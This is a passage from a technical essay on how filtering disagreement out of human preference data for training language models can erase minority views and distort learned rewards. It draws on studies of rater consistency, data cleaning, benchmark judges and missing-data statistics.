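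Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an unstable label still carries some information if it reflects an opinion formed on the spot. If a rater would choose A in 75% of contexts, a developer can defensibly train on that as a weak preference, they argue. They recommend discarding or down-weighting only the non-attitudes. To remove greetings and similar exchanges, it would be enough to filter by content without using the labels, and such a filter can't favor one side of a dispute.

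### Removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

Removing whole raters is riskier. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another way to measure consistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (variance expected in the same number of that rater's scores picked at random)

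A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the scores.

This measure can make a rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones look erratic. PluriHarms was designed to include prompts of varying severity, so a single theme can contain both kinds. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt involving children has a ratio of 0, while one who gives 20 to the mild prompts and 95 to the serious ones has a much higher ratio, even though the second rater is responding to real differences in severity.

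The same problem affects the 13-point gap in harm scores between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But people who treat whole subjects as off limits will look stricter and more consistent than people who judge case by case, so the filter may be selecting for a style of moral judgment.

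The paper's headline figure of 18.6% for flipped majority verdicts also looks too high, because it appears to be the sum of two separate results. The simulation in its appendix repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of the raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts (7%). The effect of removing the less consistent half is therefore closer to 11%.

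Even 11% may be higher than in a typical dataset, because PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would change if the team removed half the raters at random. The 13-point difference in average scores is harder to attribute to chance, and it means the remaining panel would be stricter.

A developer who checked the demographics of the removed raters would probably miss this shift. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, and none of them helped much. The removed raters could therefore resemble the whole panel demographically and still hold more permissive views on average. Inconsistency ratios also had over four times as much variance between prompt themes as between raters, so a filter that used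 them to drop individual ratings would remove more from some themes than from others.

Simpler quality checks can also change who is on a panel. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The published counts before and after show that these were 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been less careful, and 19 removals are too few to establish a pattern. But in PluriHarms men tended to give lower harm scores, so removing more men could make a panel stricter even if every removal was justified.

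### Who disagrees with whom?

If disagreement follows group lines, a filter that deletes outvoted labels will delete more of some groups' labels than others'. Whether disagreement follows group lines depends heavily on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks et al., 2025) used raters' demographics to predict their ratings in five datasets. Demographics did little to predict the safety ratings in DICES. They were much more predictive for ratings of toxic comments and of conversations between doctors and patients, where age mattered most.

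Yet the overall level of agreement was similar in all three datasets, between 0.24 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer can't tell from the amount of disagreement whether discarding the disputed data would affect one group more than another.

Li and colleagues also found that features of the prompt accounted for 27% of the variance in PluriHarms harm scores, while raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower scores, and those who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher ones.

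That leaves most of the variance unexplained, and the rest isn't necessarily noise. People of the same age, sex and politics can firmly disagree about what a chatbot should discuss. Since each person scored each prompt only once, the study can't separate such disagreement from careless scoring. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with DICES, even though it has more than 100 ratings per conversation.

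A weak overall link can also hide one group with standards of its own. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether an AI judge can stand in for a human rater. It replaces one of three human ratings with the AI's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small allowance. On DICES, four AI judges passed when the panels drew on all raters. When each panel came from a single demographic group, three of the four failed with Latino raters.

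Aroyo and colleagues had found that, by one measure, Latino raters agreed with each other more than other groups did. Together, the two results suggest that Latino raters share a standard that most of the AI judges missed. But the higher agreement also made the test harder to pass, because the allowance shrinks as human agreement rises. If the mismatch is real, a filter that lets such a judge dispute human labels would probably discard more of the Latino raters' labels than of other groups' labels.

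Ordinary raters also disagree with specialists. In DICES, an in-house safety expert disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. In nearly nine out of ten of those cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying company policy as well as greater knowledge. Either way, a specialist might reject a label that ordinary raters agree on, and a unanimity filter would keep it.

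### Disputes that never reach the dataset

A filter can discard only the disagreements that the data contain, and some are missing from the start. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among answers selected to reflect different values, with some traditional or religious and others secular, and some stressing security and others self-expression. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned toward each combination of values. Nationality would therefore be a poor predictor of which answers someone prefers.

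The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, all 21 leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, and their scores matched only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure is uncertain because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right on 80–91% of answers whose values the team already knew.

This affects preference data because raters usually compare answers that developers sampled repeatedly from one or more models. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. Using several models did not solve the problem. Standard methods struggled when Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to train models toward particular values using PRISM, whose answers come from 21 models.

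The shortage of contrasting answers may also explain some of the disagreement about taste in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The Meta team gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person might want comfort that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular reply. If both answers are secular, they can disagree only about things like length, warmth or format, so their votes don't reflect their difference in values.

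Developers can get more varied answers from a model by asking for them. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues prompted a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Data collected this way would record more of people's disagreements about values, so a filter on disagreement would have more to remove.

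## Why do filtered models often score better?

Filtering discards some sincere disagreement, but it can raise scores a lot. Gao and colleagues, for example, used Selective DPO to train models on the half of UltraFeedback whose labels were easiest to predict. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Mistral-7B won 12.5% of these comparisons after ordinary DPO on the full dataset and 28.9% after Selective DPO. Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, the two models gained about 7 and 8 points respectively.

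Longer answers account for part of the improvement, according to the paper. On AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate, the gains shrink from 16 and 10 points to 12 and 7, so most of the improvement still needs another explanation.

### Were the dropped pairs mistakes?

The simplest explanation is that the filter removed wrong labels, in which case reversing those labels should also help. Gao and colleagues tested this on a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, by training Mistral-7B on the pairs in order from easiest to hardest. Its win rate fell once training reached the hard pairs, even when the labels of the hardest 40% were reversed. Changing the learning rate didn't help, and neither did mixing random pairs into every batch to make the shift from easy to hard less abrupt. On UltraFeedback, reversing the labels that contradicted a reward model's scores raised win rates by less than a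 point.

These results show that most of the hard pairs were not errors, but many could still be wrong. If 30% of the labels in a group are wrong, reversing them all makes 70% wrong. Contested comparisons would produce the same result, because reversing the label on a question that divides people only replaces one side's view with the other's.

Gao and colleagues argue instead that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. As evidence, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% to 81%. Larger models would be unlikely to benefit from more of the harder pairs if those pairs were pure noise. So a filter that helps a small model may discard information that a larger one could use. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much data the largest current models should drop.

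The paper also prints three pairs from each of three difficulty levels. In the easiest pairs, the losing answers are written in baby talk. The middle pairs, near the point where performance began to decline, are correctly labeled and include a long sum and a translation from Japanese into Filipino. At least two of the three hardest pairs look mislabeled. Nine pairs are too few to generalize from, and none involves a dispute about values, but they suggest that a 50% cut-off removes legitimate hard tasks along with mistakes.

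### How widely do the gains hold?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, using Llama-3-8B and DPO for the main tests. The most successful method removes a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected answer above the chosen one. This method ranked first on all four datasets when a separate reward model scored the trained models' answers. It raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases across eight training algorithms and the same four datasets.

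Much of the data that the filter removed seems to have been low quality. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee rejected and found many poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions that gave no product details. Ghafouri and colleagues also found most of their non-attitudes in greetings. When a prompt gives the models nothing to work with, both answers tend to be poor, which helps explain why dropping pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels.

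The other methods did less well. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of 52 cases. Yeh and Li also measured the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rated the answer from the model trained on cleaned data as better or equal. Most methods scored above 50%, which looks more favorable, but two identical models would score 100% on this measure because they would tie on every prompt.

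Djuhera and colleagues tested filtering on 14 benchmarks that depend less on a judge's taste, since most cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, where answers are right or wrong. They removed the pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the label from each of five datasets, then trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each filtered dataset. The average benchmark score rose in all ten cases, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

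There is also a theoretical case. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, which is the average reward lost by choosing the answer that a learned reward model ranks first instead of the truly best one. They prove that

regret ≤ c · (squared error of the reward model)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, is higher when fewer prompts have a close contest between the best answer and its rivals. With a squared error of 0.001, the right-hand side is about 0.1c when α is near 0 and about 0.001c when α is near 1. When preferences are clear, a reward model can misjudge the size of a gap and still put the right answer first.

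This explains why clear preferences are easier to learn from, but it doesn't quite justify filtering. The regret is an average over the prompts the model will face, and users can still ask the questions behind the close comparisons after those comparisons are deleted from the training data. The proof also assumes a single true reward, so it cannot represent two groups who want different answers.

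### Easy pairs, hard pairs or something in between

Qi and colleagues, whose method selects roughly the pairs that Selective DPO would discard, reached the opposite conclusion from Gao and colleagues.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to resolve the conflict in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper for ICLR 2026. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model that gives the true reward, so that errors in measuring difficulty don't distort the comparison. Training on easy pairs, which have large reward gaps, consistently gave better results than training on pairs with small gaps, especially for smaller models. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

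This is good evidence that models learn a known reward efficiently from easy pairs. But the oracle gives each answer one true score, so a small gap here means that two answers are nearly equally good, never that half the population strongly prefers one and half the other. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a filter removes pairs that divide people in this way.

A different approach asks which pairs help a particular model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, a different team from the one that studied disagreement in MultiPref, estimated each training pair's influence on a set of validation pairs:

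influence ≈ (average gradient on the validation pairs) · (gradient on the training pair)

The gradient shows how changing the model's weights would change the loss. A high influence score means learning from the pair also improves predictions of the validation labels, and a negative score means it makes them worse. The team divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. The lowest third made the model worse at predicting held-out labels, and the highest third led to overfitting, so the middle third worked best. An approximation of this method that needs less compute kept 50–64% of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58 points over training on all of it.

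The team describes low-influence pairs as probably noisy or ambiguous, but a sincere minority vote would also score low. In the pet example, if most validation raters prefer the objection, the average gradient pushes the model toward objecting, and a vote for the list pushes it the other way. The team also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, so a low score depends partly on the model and can't by itself show that a label is bad.

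### Better pairs or just fewer of them?

A model trained on fewer pairs takes fewer training steps and usually stays closer to its starting point. If training on the full dataset moves the model too far, training on a random half might also produce a better score, and little of the improvement would be due to how the filter selects pairs. To test this, the filtered subset should be compared with a random subset of the same size.

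The main results from Gao and colleagues, Yeh and Li, and Djuhera and colleagues all lack this control because they compare filtered data with the full dataset. Gao and colleagues come closest to it in a separate set of runs, where they tracked win rates during one pass through the data in random order. At the midpoint of that pass, a model has seen a random half of the data. Gao and colleagues report that easier pairs did consistently better in these runs, across four models and two datasets. This is some evidence that the choice of pairs matters, although a model halfway through training is not quite the same as one that has finished training on half the data.

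One of Yeh and Li's results suggests that the size of the training set matters too. From an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, a method that ignores the labels kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. Average reward rose from 6.0 to 6.7, a larger gain than from removing the pairs with the lowest signed reward gaps. Choosing complex prompts may have helped, but how much is unknown because there was no random sample of 6,000 for comparison.

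Their data also show how noisy such comparisons are. When they removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the lowest gaps from the same dataset, the average rewards were 6.1, 5.9, 6.3 and 6.1, compared with 6.0 with no cleaning. The rewards show no clear trend, and the main comparison uses the best of the four, which makes the method look better.

Qi and colleagues gave every selection method 10% of the data. Theirs is the only study here that clearly controls for dataset size across its methods, and its results favor hard pairs. However, the best choice at 10% may differ from the best choice at 50%.

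### What the benchmarks measure

The harm from filtering appears only on benchmarks that test what the filter removed. Gao and colleagues tested Selective DPO models on six academic benchmarks. Mistral-7B scored 14.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after Selective DPO and 30.4 after ordinary DPO. They attribute the drop to the loss of mathematical examples and to a chattier style that broke the required answer format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6. Averaged over all six benchmarks, Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO for three of the four models, even though it did much better on AlpacaEval 2.

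Djuhera and colleagues had a similar experience with UltraMix. Its first version did worse than the best existing dataset on a test of instruction following, and they found that their filters had removed a large share of the information-seeking and reasoning prompts. They added back 3,000 pairs with these kinds of prompts, accepting lower prompt quality than before, and scores improved on every benchmark.

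In both cases a benchmark revealed the gap, and the developers could fix it. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model still reflects the range of human views on contested questions, so a similar loss there could go unnoticed. The loss could even raise the score, depending on how the judge treats prompts that divide people.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They gave pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to a language-model judge with the Arena-Hard instructions, and counted how often it chose a winner instead of a tie.

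| How human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| They agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people were divided as when they agreed. It was somewhat more cautious on HelpSteer2, but not for the pairs with the sharpest divisions. The judge called more ties when people saw little difference between two answers, so it could recognize similar answers, but it missed that people can strongly prefer different ones.

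When MultiPref raters disagreed over a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favored those that suggested professional help or another solution over those that only said the model couldn't comply. WildBench's own judge favored compliance even more strongly, preferring the complying answer in all 21 compliance disputes among the benchmark's most divisive prompts. In six other cases, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request and lost five times.

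Such a benchmark can reward the drift that filtering may cause. Suppose that raters split three to one on a fifth of a benchmark's prompts. A model trained on all the votes gives the majority's preferred answer to these prompts 75% of the time, while a model trained on filtered data always gives it. If the models are otherwise equal and the judge sides with the majority, the filtered model wins on 5% of all prompts and ties on the rest. Counting ties as half, its win rate is 52.5%, even though it is only better at matching the judge's preferences.

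An effect of that size could not explain Selective DPO's gains, but it could change which of two similar filters a developer adopts. The direction of the effect depends on the judge. In the pet case, most raters preferred the objection, so a judge that favors compliance would give a lower score to the model that had learned the majority's view.

The judge can also influence the filter if developers tune the cut-off on a benchmark, as Gao and colleagues suggest. They chose their 50% cut-off using runs on the same 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, though a different judge scored those runs. If a developer tunes a filter for human votes this way, the judge's preferences help determine how many dissenting votes the filter keeps.

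### Should benchmarks drop divisive prompts?

Zhang and colleagues propose that general benchmarks should include only prompts on which people largely agree. They suggest identifying divisive prompts with the reward model they used to rank WildBench's prompts, so that benchmark developers can examine and remove them.

If a benchmark left out divisive prompts, models would no longer lose points for following a defensible policy. A developer might decide that a model should refuse whenever a substantial minority thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. WildBench would penalize both choices. Without the divisive prompts, a benchmark would come closer to measuring general ability, and a filtered model could no longer gain points just by siding with the judge on contested questions.

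The drawback is that the benchmark would then have the same gap as the filtered training data. A model that had lost every minority view could score as well as one that had kept them, so developers who removed contested comparisons from training would see no drop in score. UltraMix's developers found that prompts were missing because they still had a test that depended on those prompts.

Removing divisive prompts would also be imprecise. Zhang and colleagues' reward model was only moderately good at identifying diverging pairs in HelpSteer2. Given one diverging pair and one other pair, it would rank the diverging one as more divisive about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Benchmark developers could limit the damage by moving divisive prompts to a separate audit set and scoring models on it against the spread of human votes.

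## When does dropping comparisons bias what is learned?

A benchmark without divisive prompts would hide any loss of minority views, but filtering doesn't always cause such a loss. Whether it does depends on why the labels are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the conditions under which an analyst can ignore why data are missing and still draw correct conclusions from the rest. Most filters in use violate those conditions, though the resulting bias ranges from a change of scale to a reversed preference.

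### Three reasons a label can be missing

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, which the textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates with a weighing scale:

- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every value has the same chance of being missing, as when the scale's battery runs out.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) if that chance depends only on things the analyst can observe. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but if someone recorded the surface, the failures on each surface are still a matter of luck.
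- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance still depends on the unseen value itself, as when the scale fails more often under heavy objects. An opinion poll has this problem if people with weak opinions respond less often.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that writers have used "missing at random" (MAR) in two senses. Rubin's definition requires the condition to hold only for the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most others require it to hold for any pattern the process could produce. The stricter sense is more useful for judging a filter, because a developer needs to know how the filter will behave on the next batch of data.

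In a preference comparison, the prompt and its two answers are the observed data, and the label can be missing. If a developer discards a random tenth of the pairs to save computing, the lost labels are missing completely at random (MCAR). If a filter selects pairs using only the prompt and answers, the lost labels are missing at random (MAR). A filter that depends on the label generally makes them missing not at random (MNAR) because, for the same prompt and answers, it is more likely to keep a vote for one answer than a vote for the other.

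The team that ran the filter may still have the dropped votes, in which case nothing is missing and the team can count them or train on them. Anyone who has only the filtered release has data that are missing not at random (MNAR), and may not know it. As Carpenter and Smuk (2021) explain in *Missing data*, an analyst can never establish from the available data alone whether data are MNAR or missing at random (MAR), because that would require the missing values.

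### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

Bail decisions create a similar problem. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will return for trial, but court records show this only for defendants who were released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term selective labels for cases like this, where an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

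D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. When a model rejected applicants whom loan officers had approved, the company could check repayment records to see who was right. It couldn't check the model's approvals of applicants whom the officers had rejected, because those applicants never received loans. Filtered preference data are one-sided in the same way. They can reveal a reward model's errors on clear cases, but they provide little evidence about the cases the filter removed.

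Lenders commonly train and test models only on approved applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, especially about how a model treats different groups. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that as the sample grows, the measured error rate converges on the rate among labeled cases, which can differ from the rate in the whole population.

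The cases missing from bail data differ from those an uncertainty filter removes. According to De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the cases with no outcome are often those the experts found easy, such as defendants whom every judge would detain. They propose filling these gaps with the experts' shared prediction. An uncertainty filter removes the cases on which people did not agree, so there is no shared judgment to fill them with.

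### Filters that ignore the label

Carpenter and Smuk give a short proof of when the remaining data are safe to use. Applied to preference comparisons, it starts from

P(A wins | pair, kept) = P(A wins | pair) × P(kept | pair, A wins) / P(kept | pair)

If the filter doesn't use the label, the pair is equally likely to be kept whether or not A won. The last two terms are then equal and cancel, so the kept labels have the same probabilities as in the full set.

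*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) uses this result to rank language models when people have judged only some of their answers. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou et al., 2026) builds the condition into data collection. Its method uses only the item and the AI outputs to choose which items to send to people. It does this before the items have human labels, so the choice can't depend on them. A filter that runs after labeling can also meet the condition, but its scores must come from a model that wasn't trained on the pair's label. Otherwise the label can influence the score, because the model may remember it.

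A label-free filter still changes which prompts the model sees, for example by leaving fewer close calls in the training data. If it drops every pair of a certain kind, it violates positivity, the condition that every kind of pair has some chance of being kept, called its propensity. When the propensity is zero, the proof does not apply, because it concerns the probabilities of kept labels and there are none.

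Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, calculate the effect of a zero propensity on the training objective. Their subject is active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label. They show how weights can correct for uneven selection, but if the selection rule ignores some examples altogether, then even with those weights

expected training loss = true average loss − the ignored examples' contribution to it

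A model could therefore make any prediction about the ignored examples without increasing the loss. Its predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates from the other examples.

A model can sometimes extrapolate correctly to cases left out of its training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They trained a model only on investigated calls to predict whether the child would later be placed outside the home. In the real data, the model gave fairly low risks to the calls staff had confidently set aside, which is at least consistent with the staff's judgment. In a second version of the data, with partly simulated decisions and outcomes, the same approach failed on the calls staff had correctly set aside. Tests on the investigated calls alone did not reveal the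 failure.

Almost every text prompt and answer is unique, so no dataset can cover them all. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a weaker condition, latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of the features that influence people's choices can occur. A model can then learn about a new answer from older answers with the same features. In their example, professional topics nearly always receive formal answers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of topic from that of tone.

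Filtering can remove the comparisons needed to tell two possible preferences apart. Suppose people agree about safety warnings in answers about medicines but disagree about them in answers about cooking. If a filter drops all the cooking pairs, we can't tell from the remaining data whether people like warnings in general or only in answers about medicines, even though the labels on the medicine pairs are all correct.

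### Filters that use the label

When the chance of keeping a vote depends on which answer it favors, the terms in the proof no longer cancel. Dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives a formula that covers every filter:

odds of A among kept votes = true odds of A × (chance of keeping a vote for A) / (chance of keeping a vote for B)

A Bradley–Terry reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the filter changes the gap by the logarithm of the ratio between the share of votes it keeps for an option and the share it keeps against it. In the pet case, the true odds are 3 to 1 for the objection. If a filter keeps 95% of the votes for the objection and 50% of the votes against it, the odds become 5.7 to 1, and apparent support rises from 75% to 85%. If the filter deletes every vote against it, the odds become infinite.

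Losing votes at a rate that depends on which answer won doesn't always distort the learned preferences. If a fault in the interface lost half of all votes for whichever answer appeared on the left, the left answer's votes would be kept at half the rate of the right answer's in every pair. A model with a separate term for position could account for the missing votes with that term and still learn the right preferences. Carpenter and Smuk describe this exception for logistic regression, which Bradley–Terry resembles. It also lets medical researchers compare patients with a disease to a separately chosen group without it. The exception doesn't cover uncertainty filters, because whether they drop a vote for A over B depends on the content of both answers as well as on the vote.

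A filter based on a model's predictions can also reverse a preference. If the scoring model wrongly gives the list of ways to discipline a pet a 60% chance of winning, a rule that drops labels with a predicted probability below 50% will delete the three votes for the objection and keep the one for the list.

Removing whole raters is harder to classify, because a check on a rater's consistency or speed may not use their vote on the pair at all. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of bail, a judge who decides on release doesn't know whether the defendant will return, but may rely on impressions that are missing from the records and related to the outcome. The labels are then missing not at random (MNAR) for anyone who has only the records. Similarly, if careful and careless raters have different preferences and the dataset doesn't identify them, removing the careless ones shifts the votes. For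 example, Ghafouri and colleagues got a stricter panel by filtering PluriHarms for consistency.

If the dataset records the relevant trait, an analyst can compare users who share it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that positivity must then hold within each group of users. A filter could keep many votes on a topic and still violate positivity by removing all of one group's votes on it.

### Why unanimity multiplies the reward gap

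A unanimity filter is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose k raters vote independently on a pair, and each prefers A with probability p. All k choose A with probability p^k, and all k choose B with probability (1 − p)^k. The filter drops everything else, so among the kept pairs

odds of A = (p / (1 − p))^k

apparent reward gap = k × true reward gap

For pairs like the pet one, with p = 0.75 and four raters, requiring unanimity raises the odds in favor of the majority answer from 3:1 to 81:1. When raters are equally likely to choose either answer, the odds stay even, though only an eighth of such pairs would survive.

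If one shared reward explains everyone's votes, filtering changes the scale of the learned reward but not how it ranks answers. Every gap between rewards grows by the same factor k, so if r fits the full data, k × r fits the kept data just as well. In the formula for the ideal policy, multiplying the reward by k is the same as dividing β by k, so a developer who tunes β may partly undo the effect without knowing it.

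When the number of raters varies between pairs, however, the apparent reward gaps may not fit any single set of scores. Suppose A beats B by 1 point of reward and B beats C by 1 point, so A beats C by 2. If three raters compare A with B, five compare B with C, and three compare A with C, the apparent gaps are 3, 5 and 6. A single set of scores would require the gap between A and C to be 8, the sum of the other two.

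Majority voting is a gentler way to clean labels, since it keeps every pair and replaces the individual votes with the majority label. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies a linear model in which all raters apply the same standard with some random error. It proves that training on majority labels gives the model's weights the right direction but inflates their size roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of raters. With three raters and p = 0.74, for example, a majority vote raises A's apparent support to 83%, and a unanimity filter raises it to 96%.

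Cheng and colleagues also give a good argument for cleaning. If raters differ in how reliably they apply the shared standard and the model of their errors is wrong, adding raters improves an estimate based on all the votes only up to a limit, while an estimate based on majority labels keeps getting more precise. When the model is right, using all the votes is better. In their experiments, on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, models trained on majority labels gave less accurate probabilities and made more classification errors than models trained on all the votes. Their theory doesn't cover contested comparisons, though, because it assumes that all raters would agree if they made no errors.

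### What happens to a minority

Consider 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of answers and three raters drawn at random from a large pool. On 900 easy prompts, every rater has a 95% chance of choosing the better answer. The other 100 are contested. Four-fifths of the pool prefer A on these prompts and choose it 90% of the time, while the remaining fifth prefer B and choose it 90% of the time. A random rater therefore chooses A with probability

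0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A unanimity filter keeps about 772 of the easy prompts and 42 of the contested ones.

| | All votes | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Contested prompts as a share of the data | 10% | 5.2% |
| Support for A on contested prompts | 74% | 95.8% |
| Minority raters' share of labels on contested prompts | 20% | 5.5% |

The filter halves the share of contested prompts, but it changes the mix of votes on them even more. It keeps half of the votes from majority raters, because the other two raters usually agree with them, but only 12% of the votes from minority raters. Nearly half of the minority votes it keeps are for A, the answer those raters usually reject, compared with a tenth before filtering. The minority's votes for B fall from 18% of the labels on contested prompts to less than 3%.

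In the kept data alone, the question would look hardly contested, and the easy prompts would look even clearer. Only about one filtered dataset in nine would contain any easy prompt with the wrong label. When the labels on the easy prompts all agree, no finite reward gap fits them best. Cheng and colleagues warn about the same instability when majority voting removes all the errors from a dataset.

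The result depends on mixing the two groups within each panel. If all three raters on a prompt came from the same group, with a fifth of the panels drawn from the minority, majority and minority panels would be unanimous equally often. Support for A would rise only to 80%, and minority raters would still supply a fifth of the labels. Following the usual advice to put people with different views on the same panel therefore makes a unanimity filter more harmful to the minority.

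Removing raters can shift the votes too. If a quality check removed half of the minority raters and none of the majority, support for A would rise from 74% to 81%, even without a unanimity filter.

### When the ranking reverses

In the example above, A stays ahead of B because the filter exaggerates a majority but never overturns it on a given pair. But a reward model has to apply what it learns from some prompts to others, and the filter changes how much each kind of prompt counts.

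Suppose the answers in each pair differ only in whether they end with a safety warning, and the reward model has a single coefficient for warnings that it uses on every prompt. On everyday questions, which make up 82% of the prompts, 40% of raters prefer the answer with the warning. On questions about medicines, which make up the other 18%, 90% do. Overall support for warnings is

0.82 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 49%

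The best coefficient is therefore slightly negative, at −0.04. With five raters per pair, a unanimity filter keeps 9% of the everyday pairs and 59% of those about medicines. Everyday questions fall to 40% of the data, overall support for warnings rises to 64%, and the coefficient becomes +0.59. The model now rewards warnings even on everyday questions, where 60% of raters preferred answers without them. With three raters per pair, support would rise to 51%, just enough to make the coefficient positive.

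The reversal comes entirely from the changed mix of prompts. If the filter only exaggerated the majorities, overall support would fall to 28%, because most prompts are everyday ones, where the majority is against warnings. If it only changed the mix, support would rise to 70%. So a label-free filter could cause the same reversal by keeping the same share of each kind of prompt as this filter does, even though the labels it kept would have the right probabilities.

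A model with separate coefficients for everyday questions and medicines would avoid the problem. Real reward models are large neural networks that can learn many such distinctions, so they should be less vulnerable than the model in this example. Farquhar and colleagues found some support for this. Correcting the selection bias improved linear regression, where each data point affects the whole fitted line, but it was often useless or harmful for neural networks, where a point mostly affects predictions about similar cases. They think the bias may even help a network generalize. But they were choosing informative examples to label, often the uncertain ones, so the benefit may not carry over to a filter that removes uncertain examples. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that reward models can pick up features that merely correlate with what people want, and a general bonus for warnings would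 be a mistake of this kind.

Even a model with a separate score for every answer can get the ranking wrong if no single reward describes the whole population of raters. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. Sixty percent of raters prefer the refusal, then the partial answer, then the full one. The other 40% prefer the partial answer, then the full one, then the refusal. All raters vote according to their true preferences, and each pair of answers gets the same number of votes.

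The partial answer is a natural compromise that everyone prefers to the full answer, and it loses to the refusal only 60–40. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes ranks the partial answer first, 0.3 points ahead of the refusal. If we keep only the comparisons on which three raters all agree, the refusal appears to beat each of the other answers 77–23, and the fitted model ranks it first, 0.3 points ahead of the partial answer. The filter changes the ranking without changing the winner of any pair, because it makes the refusal's narrow wins look large.

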